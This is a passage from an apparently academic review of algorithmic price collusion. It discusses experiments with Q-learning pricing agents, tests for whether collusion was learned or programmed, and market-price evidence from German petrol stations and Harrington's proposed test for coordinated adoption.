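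An observer who saw only the agents' choices could mistake these cycles for price wars and truces. Freezing the agents would show the difference, because a frozen agent without memory makes the same choice whatever its rival did last.

Some firms may have reason to use software that ignores rivals' prices, since collecting them costs money. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, simulated two sellers that estimate demand from their own prices and sales alone. Of three runs with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. When the sellers kept experimenting at a steady rate, prices went to the competitive level. Sellers that tracked their rivals' prices earned more than those that did not, so ignoring rivals is a poor way for a firm to seek high prices.

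### Price wars after a price rise

The agents that Calvano and colleagues trained have a memory and respond to price cuts, so this kind of coupling can't fully explain their behaviour. But Epivent and Lambin (2022), in *On Algorithmic Collusion and Reward-Punishment Schemes*, found that the same kind of agents also start a price war when a rival raises its price. When the agents could choose only prices below the competitive level, they even punished moves up towards it. Cartels have little reason to punish a member for charging more. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Epivent and Lambin point out that documented human collusion contains nothing similar.

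In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues reply that this is still genuine collusion. A grim trigger, the textbook punishment, also responds to any departure from the agreed price, including a rise. This is correct in theory, so a price war after a rise is consistent with punishment. But they also admit they find it puzzling that agents learning purely by trial and error end up punishing rises.

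Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) object more broadly in *Artificial Collusion* that strategies that are not collusive can produce the same drop and return. In a simple example, sellers can charge either 1.47 or 1.925. Seller A always charges 1.925. Seller B does the same, except that it charges 1.47 for one period after A undercuts it. If a researcher forces A to cut its price, A earns an extra 0.030 at once. In the next period B charges 1.47 while A is back at 1.925, which costs A 0.220, and then prices return to normal. A loses money overall, and the price chart looks like collusion. But B could undercut A forever without any response, so B is giving up profit it could easily earn and the two policies are not an equilibrium.

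Forcing B to cut as well would reveal the flaw in this example. Den Boer and colleagues argue that, in general, a researcher would have to check every possible deviation. This is feasible with two prices, because each seller has only 16 possible strategies, which makes 256 pairs, but with 15 prices the number of pairs has 530 digits.

They did the full check for two prices. Each of three strategies formed an equilibrium when both sellers used it: always charging the competitive price, the grim trigger, and "win-stay, lose-shift". A seller using win-stay, lose-shift charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period, and the low price if they didn't. After one seller cuts its price, both therefore charge the low price for one period and then return to the high price.

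Of 1,000 simulated pairs, 41% ended with both sellers using win-stay, lose-shift and 2.4% with both using the grim trigger. Another 3.6% always charged the competitive price. The remaining 53% or so ended with pairs of strategies that were not equilibria, though some of them still charged high prices. Some sellers in this small market therefore did learn to punish price cuts, but an investigator who assumed that every high price depended on punishment would often have been wrong.

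Punishment can appear only late in training, as in the standard market. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once sellers price at random less than about 29% of the time. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined these objections together in a single experiment. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the standard two-seller market for two million periods each, then froze the agents' policies and ran every test on those same policies.

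The original result held up. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.303, from 1.775 to roughly the competitive price. In 1,006 pairs, both sellers returned to their earlier prices or price cycle, after an average of 4.7 periods.

The researchers then forced one seller up to the monopoly price instead. If both sellers start at 1.775 and one moves to 1.925, the other's profit for that period rises 23% under the demand formula, from 0.322 to 0.396. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival still cut its price below the usual level, to about 1.51, and prices then recovered as before.

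In most pairs, prices returned after a cut because they had nowhere else to settle. When two frozen sellers meet, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state. From any starting point, the sellers must eventually reach a state that has already occurred, and prices then repeat forever. Mathematicians call the repeating part an attractor, and it can be a single pair of prices or a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 states led to the same attractor, so prices had to return to it after a cut, a rise or any other disturbance.

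Calvano and colleagues had reported much the same result in 2020. In 92% of their sessions, prices returned to normal from every possible state. They took this as evidence that the agents had learned to restart cooperation after any disruption, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take it as evidence that the return is not a response to cheating in particular. The two readings are partly compatible, because an agent that had learned to restore high prices after any disruption would also produce a single attractor.

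Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested how much of the pattern depends on training by filling 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers. After a forced deviation, these untrained pairs still returned to their earlier prices in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for trained pairs. The untrained pairs took 14 periods on average to return, and the trained pairs took 5. A return to earlier prices is therefore common even without training, though training makes it faster and more reliable.

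This leaves the low prices in between, which look most like punishment. Some of them could come from the tables' starting values. According to den Boer and colleagues, the best price against a rival that prices at random is 1.58, and the starting values assume that kind of rival. In a state it had rarely visited, a seller would therefore charge about 1.58, which looks like a deliberate cut from 1.775. This can't be the full explanation, because the average response is lower than 1.58. Calvano and colleagues also estimate that the starting value makes up only 3% of a cell's final value after about 20 random visits. However, many of those visits happen early in training, when the rival really is pricing mostly at random.

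### Does cutting the price pay?

The case for punishment depends on whether the response makes cutting unprofitable. In the experiment by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a seller forced to cut for one period gained 0.035 on average in that period. Its profits then fell short of normal while the rival's price was low, and these later losses added up to 0.208 after discounting. The net result was

0.035 − 0.208 = −0.173

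A seller that stays at 1.775 earns 0.322 per period, or 0.322 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.44 in total discounted profit. The cut therefore reduces that total by a little under 3%, close to what Calvano and colleagues found. The cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs, or 92%. In the other 78, the rival responded too mildly to cancel the gain.

In this test, however, the seller that cuts its price immediately returns to its old policy. A more careful cheater would keep choosing prices based on the rival's responses. Because the rival's policy is frozen, its response in every state is known, and a computer can calculate the most profitable plan exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for all 2,048 agents. The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by 93.7% at most. Only 124 agents were already doing as well as possible, and only one pair consisted of two such agents.

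A price cut can fail the one-period test and still be the start of a profitable plan, as in this made-up example. Both sellers normally charge 1.78. Seller A cuts to 1.62, and B responds with 1.54. Under its old policy, A would now join the price war, but it charges 1.66 instead. The sellers have hardly ever been in the resulting state, and B's table happens to list a price of 1.85 for both that state and the next, so A can stay at 1.66 indefinitely.

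| Period | A charges | B charges | A earns | A would have earned at 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.355 | 0.323 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 1.54 | 0.230 | 0.323 |
| 3 onwards | 1.66 | 1.85 | 0.383 | 0.323 |

A loses money in the second period and gains 0.060 in every period from the third onwards. With a discount factor of 0.95, the whole plan is worth about 16% more than leaving the price alone. B punished the first cut, but the punishment did not make the plan unprofitable for A.

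Agents rarely find such holes in training. To discover this one, A must cut its price at random and then, in the next period, try a price other than the one its table ranks highest. If A prices at random 2% of the time, it picks two random prices in a row once in 2,500 periods, and this particular pair about once in 560,000. Single cuts followed by a return to the old policy are much more common, which helps explain why agents learn that those cuts are unprofitable.

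Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the agents never try the profitable deviations, rather than because punishment enforces the high prices. They compare the outcome to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs are accurate about what happens in play but untested about what would happen otherwise. They accept that retaliation may still help discourage simple price cuts.

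Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's figures seem to conflict with an earlier claim. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions both sellers were playing a best reply along the path of prices they actually charged, with an average shortfall of 0.2%. They concluded that even a very smart opponent could gain little by exploiting a trained agent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only a single price change followed by a return to the agent's own policy. If so, both results can be right, but the earlier one is weak evidence of how much a smart opponent could gain.

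Training also differed, because the 1,024 pairs stopped after a fixed time whether or not their policies had settled. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to estimate that average precisely, but the result suggests that longer training removes some of the policies' weaknesses.

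How much the 17.5% matters depends on who the rival is. A firm with engineers and a copy of its competitor's frozen policy could find the best plan, and the high prices would not last. Two ordinary Q-learning agents will probably never search for that plan, and their customers pay 1.775 whether or not a more profitable plan exists.

### Faster learners punish less reliably

Nearly all of this evidence comes from agents that store their policies in small tables. Frick ran the forced-deviation test on his faster neural-network agents, which can charge any price within a range. After 50,000 periods, the forced cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests, compared with 92% for the Q-learning agents above. The profit index averaged 0.30 over 100 runs and ranged from about 0.10 to 0.60.

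Both numbers are hard to interpret as measures of collusion. Frick gives an index of 0.40 for sellers that price uniformly at random, so an index of 0.30 doesn't by itself show that the agents learned to cooperate. The share of unprofitable cuts was also higher early in training, at 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. At the competitive price, a seller's best reply is the price it already charges, so the forced "cut" changes almost nothing and there is no gain to punish. Passing the test is therefore informative only when prices are well above the competitive level.

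The evidence of punishment is better in the runs that passed at high prices. After a cut, both sellers lowered their prices, then raised them in small steps, each matching the other. Of the cuts that were unprofitable when they lasted one period, 83% were still unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five, and the rest gained the seller only hundredths of a percent.

Frick also mapped the frozen policies of one representative run and found two resting points, one at a high price and one near the competitive price. Prices climbed back to the high point after a small cut but settled at the low one after a large cut. If there were only one resting point, prices would return to it after every disturbance. A response that depends on the size of the cut looks more like a rule for responding to cheating, although other runs had only one resting point.

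In the other 64% of tests, the price cut was profitable, but the gain was usually at most about 1%, so a seller would have had little reason to make it. About 20% of the runs with profitable cuts showed some punishment, but it was too weak to deter the cut. Frick did not compute the best possible plan against each agent, so his results include no figure comparable to the 17.5%.

Learning sellers can also reach high profits quickly without punishing price cuts. Frick trained agents with proximal policy optimisation, another popular learning method, and they reached a profit index above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever the rival did.

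### What a drop and return establishes

When a frozen seller lowers its price after a forced cut and later raises it again, its pricing must depend on past prices. This rules out sellers without memory and sellers that always charge a high price, including the fast learners that Frick describes. If the cut also loses money, the response is strong enough to deter that particular cut.

The return is only weak evidence of training, because it occurred in 99.2% of trials with trained pairs and 70.4% of trials with random tables, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. An investigator would learn more by forcing the price up as well as down and by calculating the best plan against the frozen rival. If a seller responded to cuts, ignored rises and left no profitable plan open, its behaviour would be very hard to explain as an accident of its table.

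A programmer could also write a rule that punishes a price cut and then forgives it, so a price drop followed by a recovery is weak evidence on whether an agent learned to collude or a person told it to.

The dispute also complicates Sethi's proposed test for learning agents. Even if both sides' experts examined the same frozen policies, one expert could show that a simple price cut lost money and the other that a better-planned cut would have made money. The court would have to decide how complete a punishment must be to count as punishment.

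## Signs that might separate learned from programmed collusion

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, trained Q-learning agents in a market even simpler than the standard one. Sixty customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller and will pay at most 4. Production costs nothing, and sellers can charge any whole number from 0 to 5. With two sellers, prices averaged 3.97, almost the monopoly price of 4. In the states that play could reach, the agent Werner judged best had learned a rule that fits in three lines:

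- If both sellers charged 4 last period, charge 4.
- If both charged 1, charge 4.
- Otherwise, charge 1.

Den Boer and colleagues often found the strategy win-stay, lose-shift in their two-price market. A programmer could easily write the same strategy by hand. A pricing policy is a function from past prices to the next price, and a learned table and a hand-written rule can be the same function. If they are, both programs will charge the same price in any test.

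Behaviour alone therefore can't prove where a policy came from, but it can shift the odds if some traits are more common in trained policies than in programmed ones. Researchers have measured such traits in thousands of trained agents but rarely in rules that people wrote, so most likelihood ratios depend on a guess about how common the trait is in programmed policies.

Even a perfect test of this kind would not always show whether an algorithm discovered collusion or was instructed to collude, because a person can also instruct a learning agent through its reward. The signs below help show only whether someone wrote the pricing rule.

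### Tidy and untidy tables

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two versions of their threshold rule by hand. The forgiving rule punishes a rival only while the rival's price is below the threshold. The permanent rule punishes the same cuts, but never raises its price again once its own last price is the competitive one. In a simulation, a scripted rival cut to the lowest available price for five periods and then returned to its earlier price. The forgiving rule kept its price low for exactly five periods, and the permanent rule kept its price low for good.

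On a colour map with one square per state, the hand-written tables show clean bands, while the trained tables are speckled all over. Calvano and colleagues found the same disorder in their own agents. Even among sessions that had settled on the same pair of prices, the only pattern they could recognise in the agents' responses to other prices was that the agents charged less.

The speckle probably appears because agents rarely visit most states once random pricing dies out, and so have little experience of them. A programmer would instead write a short rule that covers all 225 states, including those that will never come up.

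This disorder is harder to measure. Holding each agent's own last price at its usual level, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared its response to its rival's last price with the response that would earn the most in a single round. The rank correlation averaged 0.18 across 2,048 agents and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. But an orderly rule can also score low. If the high price is 1.78, the tenth of the 15 available prices, a hand-written win-stay, lose-shift rule would score about 0.12, because it responds to a rival's price rise exactly as it does to a cut. The forgiving rule with its threshold at that price would score about 0.85, above every trained agent. A low score shows that an agent isn't following the short-run best reply, but it doesn't show whether somebody wrote the agent's rule.

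Werner's results also show that training can produce tidy tables. The tables for two sellers had 216 cells instead of 3,375, and with the best agent's settings the rate of random pricing took about 70 million periods to halve. About 39% of agents trained with those settings learned some version of win-stay, lose-shift. Werner also ranked agents from all settings by expected profit across every state, with a penalty for each state in which they failed to choose the best reply. A firm might choose which agent to release in a similar way. In two-seller markets, the top 100 agents had all learned the same three-line rule.

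A firm that trains for long enough and keeps only its best agent may therefore end up with a table as tidy as a programmer's, at least in the states that matter. Traces of training can remain in other states. In the three-seller version of the market, Werner's best agent followed the same rule with a few exceptions. After prices of 4, 3 and 0 it charged 4, and after 4, 4 and 2 it charged 3. These states never arise once the trained agents have settled, so the exceptions did not reduce its profit and training did not remove them. It is hard to see why a programmer would have written them.

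An investigator who has a frozen copy of the policy should look closely at how it behaves in states that normal play never reaches. Rule-based software may also contain odd exceptions if staff have patched it over the years for particular products or competitors, but somebody at the firm should be able to say what they were for.

### A rival that never forgives

A seller that had learned to avoid punishment would not cut its price against a rival that punishes cuts forever. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by pairing each trained agent with such a rival, a scripted grim trigger. They started both sellers at the high price, so the agent only had to leave its own price alone to keep prices high. From a random start, the grim trigger would usually have treated the first prices as a cut and charged the competitive price from then on, leaving the agent no cooperation to lose.

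Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77%) cut their price within four periods and started a permanent price war. In a small check of agents trained until their policies settled, four out of five did the same.

A programmer who wanted high prices would have little reason to write a rule that undercuts a grim-trigger rival. The forgiving rule keeps its price up for as long as the rival does, so it would never cut first. This follows from the rule itself, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did not run their hand-written rules against the grim trigger. If we assume, purely for illustration, that one programmed colluder in ten would undercut such a rival, then undercutting would favour training by 7.7 to 1, and holding the price would favour programming by about 4 to 1.

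The result can depend on the price at which the test starts. A hand-written rule that always returns to 1.78 would undercut a punisher that enforces 1.925, and would look the same as the trained agents. A trained agent that usually charges 1.70 may have almost no experience of what happens at 1.85, so its price cut there could just reflect its initial values. A fairer test would start each agent at its own usual price and have the punisher enforce that price.

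In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) trained 1,000 Q-learning policies and computed the most profitable strategy an opponent could use against each one. Many policies could be exploited, but others kept prices high and earned good profits for both sides, because the opponent's best strategy was to cooperate. A firm would prefer to release one of these robust policies, which are also the least likely to start a losing price war that would reveal them.

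### Survival with a new partner

Two agents that trained together may each have learned a general rule, or only how to adapt to each other. A rematching test distinguishes these possibilities by pairing agents from different training runs.

Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, leaving learning on but turning random pricing off. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then climbed again as the new partners adapted. They settled in less than a tenth of the time the original training took, at a somewhat lower profit.

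Agents that have stopped learning do not recover collusive prices when they are matched with new partners. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, rematched frozen agents in a version of the market with 20 prices. The new pairs earned competitive profits on average, however long they played. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with their own agents, and across 2,000 new pairings the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. About 7% of the new pairs priced below the competitive level. Agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price did no better, at 0.138, so the new pairs failed because they responded badly to each other on the way to a high price, not because they were aiming for different prices.

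Collusion between firms that install the same hand-written rule need not collapse when the firms are rematched. Two copies of win-stay, lose-shift, for example, reach the high price within two periods from any starting point, whichever firms run them, so a collapse after rematching is evidence of training.

The evidence, however, is the fall in the score, not the low score itself. Suppose two copies of the forgiving rule start with one price above the threshold and one below it. Each copy responds to the other's last price, so they swap places every period. If both start low, they stay low. With a high price of 1.78, two copies would average about 0.27 on the price index across all 225 starting states. That is a poor score for a rule written to collude, but it would be the same whichever copy the rule was paired with.

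Hand-written rules can also fail when paired with unfamiliar ones. Two programmers working separately might choose 1.70 and 1.85 as their high prices, and each rule's normal price could then trigger the other's punishment. If a rule still colludes with a new partner, that is better evidence that the two firms share a design than that a person wrote the rule. Results also depend on who the partner is. When Werner paired the best agent with human subjects, prices averaged 2.61, close to the 2.48 that two humans reached, and a hand-written copy of the same rule would have produced the same average.

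Learned collusion can also survive a change of partners. Eschenbaum and colleagues repeated their experiment with agents that could see only their own last price. These agents reached high prices in some markets, mainly those with higher costs, and kept them almost unchanged with new partners. A new partner can't disturb the prices because a frozen agent that sees only its own last price produces the same sequence whoever it faces.

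An agent that doesn't respond to its rival's prices can't punish the rival for cutting them. But *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) finds that such agents can still learn to keep prices high through "self-punishment", in which a seller that cuts its price is hurt by its own later prices instead of its rival's. An investigator who finds that high prices survive rematching should therefore check whether the agent responds to its rival. If it doesn't, the survival of high prices isn't evidence that the collusion was programmed.

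Agents that keep learning after their release provide another clue. Luo and colleagues let rematched agents play for 10,000 rounds, which is about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. Agents that had not trained together but adapted quickly reached a profit index of about 0.70. Agents that had trained together could exceed 0.80 with little or no adaptation, as could agents that started from identical random tables. Luo and colleagues suggest that patterns like this could help identify prior coordination. The patterns would be evidence of shared training or a shared starting point, perhaps from a common supplier, but not of a hand-written rule.

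### The shape of a punishment

In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) describe how two frozen sellers respond to each other. Their description uses no information about costs or demand. They draw each possible pair of last-period prices as a point, with an arrow to the pair the sellers would charge next. The arrows from any point eventually lead to an attractor, which is a price pair or cycle that repeats forever.

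The paper's smallest example has three prices, low (the competitive price), middle, and high (the monopoly price), so the graph has nine points, one for each pair of prices. If both sellers always charge the low price, all nine arrows lead to low–low. If both use win-stay, lose-shift, high–high leads to itself, low–low leads to high–high, and the other seven points lead to low–low. Two counts distinguish these graphs.

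*Attractor in-degree* is the number of arrows that end at the attractor, including any arrow from the attractor to itself. For a cycle, it is the average over the points in the cycle. The competitive graph has an in-degree of 9. The collusive graph has an in-degree of 2, because only high–high and low–low lead directly to high–high.

*Maximum betweenness* measures how much the routes pass through a single bottleneck. It is the largest number of points whose routes to the attractor pass through any one point outside it, counting that point itself. In the competitive graph it is 1, because every route goes directly to the attractor. In the collusive graph it is 8, because every route to high–high goes through low–low, which is the punishment.

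Eschenbaum and Meylahn then checked how closely these counts follow the collusion index, computed from profits:

| Policies examined | Maximum betweenness | Attractor in-degree |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 equilibria of the three-price game | +0.94 | −0.83 |
| 1,800 Q-learning pairs with 15 prices | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| 600 pairs trained with another form of Q-learning | +0.66 | −0.41 |
| 500 trained pairs and 500 rematched pairs | +0.69 | −0.60 |

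The weight on future profits varied across the 1,800 pairs so that some would price competitively. In every group, more collusive pairs had stronger bottlenecks and fewer direct routes to their usual prices.

These correlations measure how well the graph reveals collusion, not whether the policies were learned or programmed. The collusive strategies among the 101 equilibria have the same bottlenecks as trained agents, even though they came from mathematical enumeration rather than training. Werner's three-line rule would also produce the same graph whether an agent learned it or a person typed it in.

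Collusive training left bottlenecks in the rematched pairs' graphs, although these no longer kept prices high. The pairs' average index was only 0.14, but the busiest point in their graphs still lay on an average of 89 of 224 possible routes.

Whether a punishment ever ends is a better clue to whether collusion was learned or programmed. In 27 of the 101 equilibria, the sellers use a grim trigger: they keep prices high until one of them cuts, then never return to high prices. Eschenbaum and Meylahn report that learning does not produce graphs of this kind. In 97.7% of the 1,800 runs, the sellers' actual prices belonged to the largest connected part of the graph, whereas in a grim-trigger graph the high price sits in a small part of its own. Calvano and colleagues never saw a grim trigger in their experiments, and its share in Werner's classification was 0.00 for both two and three sellers.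 *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* applies the term "grim-trigger" to the strategies found in earlier studies, but Calvano and colleagues did not describe theirs that way.

In Werner's classification, the share of tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move, was also 0.00. This may matter more in practice because matching a competitor's price is a natural rule to program. Two tit-for-tat sellers can't recover from an accidental price cut because they take turns copying it, as two sellers using the forgiving rule do. Sellers using win-stay, lose-shift recover in two periods, which is useful during training, when accidents are frequent.

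Finding permanent punishment in a frozen policy would therefore point towards programming, but how strongly depends on how common it is among programmed and learned colluders, which nobody has established. If one programmed colluder in ten punishes permanently and one learned policy in 1,000 does, permanent punishment is 100 times as common among the programmed ones. But den Boer and colleagues found that 2.4% of pairs in their two-price market had learned the grim trigger, and at that rate it is only about four times as common. The absence of permanent punishment is weak evidence either way, because a sensible programmer would also avoid a rule that lets one data error set off punishment that never ends.

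Long and peculiar punishments suggest that an algorithm learned to collude. Among Werner's 100 best agents in three-seller markets, 53% punished for more than one period, often by moving through a sequence of unequal prices. About 81% of these strategies appeared only once in the group. Werner takes this as a sign that the agents fitted their punishments to the particular opponents they trained with. A programmer could write an equally strange sequence but would gain nothing from it.

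Drawing the graph of a real market would take a lot of work. With three sellers, 15 prices and a memory of two periods, the graph would have more than 11 million points. The authority would also have to verify that the policy it queried was the one the firm had used. Eschenbaum and Meylahn add that a bottleneck can come from an operational constraint or an arbitrary response in a state the agent rarely visited. They offer no cutoff above which a graph counts as collusive.

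### Programs designed to collude with their own copies

The hand-written rules so far have been a few lines long. A firm that set out to build a collusive program could make it much harder to recognise.

Meylahn and den Boer designed an algorithm to collude with its own copy. It makes small trial changes to its price and uses the results to decide whether to raise or lower it. If maximising joint revenue would leave one of the two firms worse off, the copies settle on a competitive outcome instead. Meylahn and den Boer note that this kind of collusion is easier when firms share information about demand.

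Loots and den Boer (2023), in *Data-driven collusion and competition in a pricing duopoly with multinomial logit demand*, remove the need for firms to share sales data. Their algorithm infers a rival's sales from the rival's public price path. They prove that it learns to charge more than the competitive price when both firms use it, and to respond optimally to a class of competitive algorithms. When the firms are unequal, maximising joint revenue can leave one worse off than competing would, so they also construct other collusive targets that always benefit both.

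A doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic collusion in a price oligopoly* (2024), extends the idea to markets with more sellers. Its algorithms can collude as long as at least one competitor runs a copy. The copies don't send each other signals, and the firms don't have to start at the same time, choose the same settings or know that they are using the same program.

A tester could easily conclude that one of these programs had learned to collude. It finds its prices from market data, so they differ between markets. It also stops colluding when it faces an unfamiliar competitor, much as trained agents do after rematching. The difference appears only when the program is paired with a copy of itself that it has never played, because it is designed to collude with any copy. Separately trained Q-learning agents also shared an algorithm, but their collusion collapsed when researchers froze and rematched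 them. An investigator would therefore need both firms' programs and would have to run them long enough for them to find their prices.

### Whether the signs would work on unlabelled programs

A blind test would show how reliable these signs are. Researchers would mix trained and hand-written pricing policies, hide the labels, and count how often a method sorted them correctly. None of the studies above did this, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. The closest methods are the simple test based on price patterns that Carissimo and colleagues propose and the graphs that Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose, but both are meant to separate collusive algorithms from competitive ones, not learned collusion from programmed collusion.

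The hand-written half of the sample would be the difficult part, because the simple punishing rules economists write to make a point in a paper may be quite different from the rules pricing managers write. The sample would also have to be large, because a test that flagged none of 50 trained policies as programmed could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%.

A firm that expected the test could make a hand-written rule look learned by putting it into a Q-learning table as the starting values and then training the agent for a while, which would probably leave some speckle. It could also make a learned policy look tidy by training for longer and replacing the table with the short rule that best describes it.

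Some of the signs would also disappear without any attempt at concealment. A firm has good commercial reasons to train its agent against many partners, including harsh ones, and to release only the version that does best. That would probably make the agent less dependent on a single partner and less likely to provoke one that punishes permanently, so the absence of these signs may only reflect better training.

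| Sign | Favours | Evidence so far | How it could be removed or imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckled responses in rarely visited states | Training | Common in 15-price tables, but Werner's best agents followed a tidy rule in the states that play could reach | Longer training and selection can remove it. Adding noise to a written rule imitates it. |
| Undercutting a rival that punishes permanently | Training | 77% of 2,048 trained agents did so. Nobody put the hand-written rules through the same test. | Training against such rivals would probably remove it. A programmer can add a price cut. |
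| Collapse with a new partner | Training | The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 | Letting agents see only their own last price removes it. Written rules with different high prices imitate it. |
| Long punishments that no other agent shares | Training | Common among Werner's best three-seller agents | Training against varied partners might remove it. A programmer can copy one. |
| Permanent punishment or tit-for-tat | Programming | Both had a share of 0.00 in Werner's markets, but 2.4% of pairs learned the grim trigger in a two-price market | Further training with random pricing would probably remove it. A programmer can choose another rule. |
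| Collusion with any copy, competition with others | Programming | Proved for algorithms designed to do this | Training against a mixture of copies and strangers might imitate it. |
| A bottleneck in the strategy graph | Neither | Follows the collusion index in trained agents and in calculated equilibria | Both training and programming can produce it. |

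## What market prices can show

Most of the tests described so far need a copy of the pricing program. A plaintiff who has not reached discovery, or an authority deciding whether to open a case, usually has only market prices and sometimes sales figures. Prices can show that competition weakened and roughly when. Some economists have also tried to infer from them whether firms coordinated and whether their software learned.

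### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. After stations adopted the software, margins rose only at those with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

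No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the team inferred adoption from the prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of its members, describe the method in a summary with the same title. The team measured how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this standard, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

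Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software just as its local market was changing. The team therefore predicted whether a station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had. A brand's headquarters can subsidise software for all its stations, but that decision shouldn't depend on conditions at any one of them. The team estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In small markets where every station adopted, margins rose by almost 40% compared with markets where none did.

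In an earlier version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found no significant change in margins at petrol stations with no competitor in their postcode. Software that only forecast demand better should have helped those stations too, so the result suggests that the software affected competition. In two-station markets, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Stations in these markets became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. Assad and colleagues conclude that the algorithms had learned that undercutting would not be profitable.

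### Why a year's delay is weak evidence of learning

The delay is consistent with the software having learned to keep prices high, because a program written to do that could do so from its first day. But people can cause delays too. Managers may have overridden the software for months before they trusted it, or the vendor may have shipped an update. Staff may also have raised the minimum price in the settings once they saw that the station across the road matched every price cut.

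The length of the delay also doesn't establish whether an algorithm learned to collude or was told to. An algorithm that sets one price per hour goes through 8,760 periods in a year, far fewer than textbook Q-learning or even Frick's faster agents needed to reach collusion. Vendors say their commercial software first trains on historical data, which could make it quicker, but they reveal little else about how it works.

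A programmer could also write a one-line rule to match a rival's price cuts, and Shell had started a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015. Assad and colleagues cite a model by Brown and MacKay in which prices rise without collusion when firms compete through algorithms. To calculate a likelihood ratio for the delay, an investigator would need to know how often margins also rise after a delay when firms install software with fixed rules. The German data don't show what kind of program each station ran, so that figure can't be calculated from them. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the petrol brands or software firms.

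### A test for coordinated adoption

The German data also don't show whether neighbouring stations bought the same pricing software. If they did, the developer's incentives matter as well as the stations'. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) proposes a way to tell from prices whether competitors who use one developer's algorithm agreed to adopt it. Plaintiffs allege such an agreement in the RealPage litigation over apartment rents.

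The most a developer can charge a firm for a pricing algorithm is the difference between what the firm earns with it and what it would earn without it. If each firm decides for itself whether to buy, an algorithm that set high prices would raise its users' profits, but a firm that didn't buy would gain even more by undercutting them. High prices would therefore reduce what firms are willing to pay for the algorithm. The developer earns more from an algorithm that keeps the average price at the competitive level but follows demand, charging more on busy days and less on quiet ones.

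If the firms have agreed that all of them will adopt the algorithm or none will, a firm that refuses to buy it has no high-priced rivals to undercut. The developer then designs the algorithm to maximise the adopters' joint profit, as a cartel manager would. As more firms adopt it, fewer outsiders remain to undercut them, and the group's most profitable price rises.

Harrington's formulas give the prices below for a market where production costs nothing and each firm sells a − p + 0.5P units. Here p is the firm's own price, P is its rivals' average price, and a is the strength of demand, which averages 1.

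| Share of firms that adopt | Adopters' average price, independent decisions | Adopters' average price, agreement | Non-adopters' price, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 1.00 | – |

The test is whether adopters' prices rise with the share of firms that adopt, either across markets or over time. Measuring how sharply prices respond to demand would not help, because the developer makes them equally responsive in both cases.

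The model assumes a single developer, linear demand and many similar firms. Harrington argues that the reasoning holds more generally, but describes ways the test can fail. If firms with high costs adopt first, the adopters' average price may fall as others join, which would hide an agreement. If the cartel also includes all the firms that don't use the software, prices will be at the monopoly level whatever the adoption rate. The test can't be used with only two firms, because an agreement has to include both. A developer who knew about the test could design the algorithm to avoid detection, but it would then be worth less to customers.

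The most important assumption for determining whether collusion was learned is that the developer chose the price level. If each firm's agent instead learned on its own to keep prices high only where its rivals were also learning agents, prices would still rise with adoption, even though nobody had agreed to anything. Harrington cites the German study as a proof of concept for the test, because adopters charged more where more stations had adopted. Assad and colleagues explain the same pattern by algorithms learning to collude tacitly. The margins are consistent with both Harrington's explanation, which points to an agreement, and theirs, which points to collusion the algorithms discovered.

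The test may still be useful early in a lawsuit, when a plaintiff only has to make an agreement plausible. Plaintiffs normally get the list of adopters in discovery, which is too late for this purpose, but the German study shows that researchers can sometimes infer adoption from prices. For EU cases, Harrington suggests combining the test with the *Eturas* ruling. A court could then presume that a firm had joined a concerted practice if it bought the algorithm knowing that its design reduced competition and that competitors could buy it too.

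### Auditing a seller's regret

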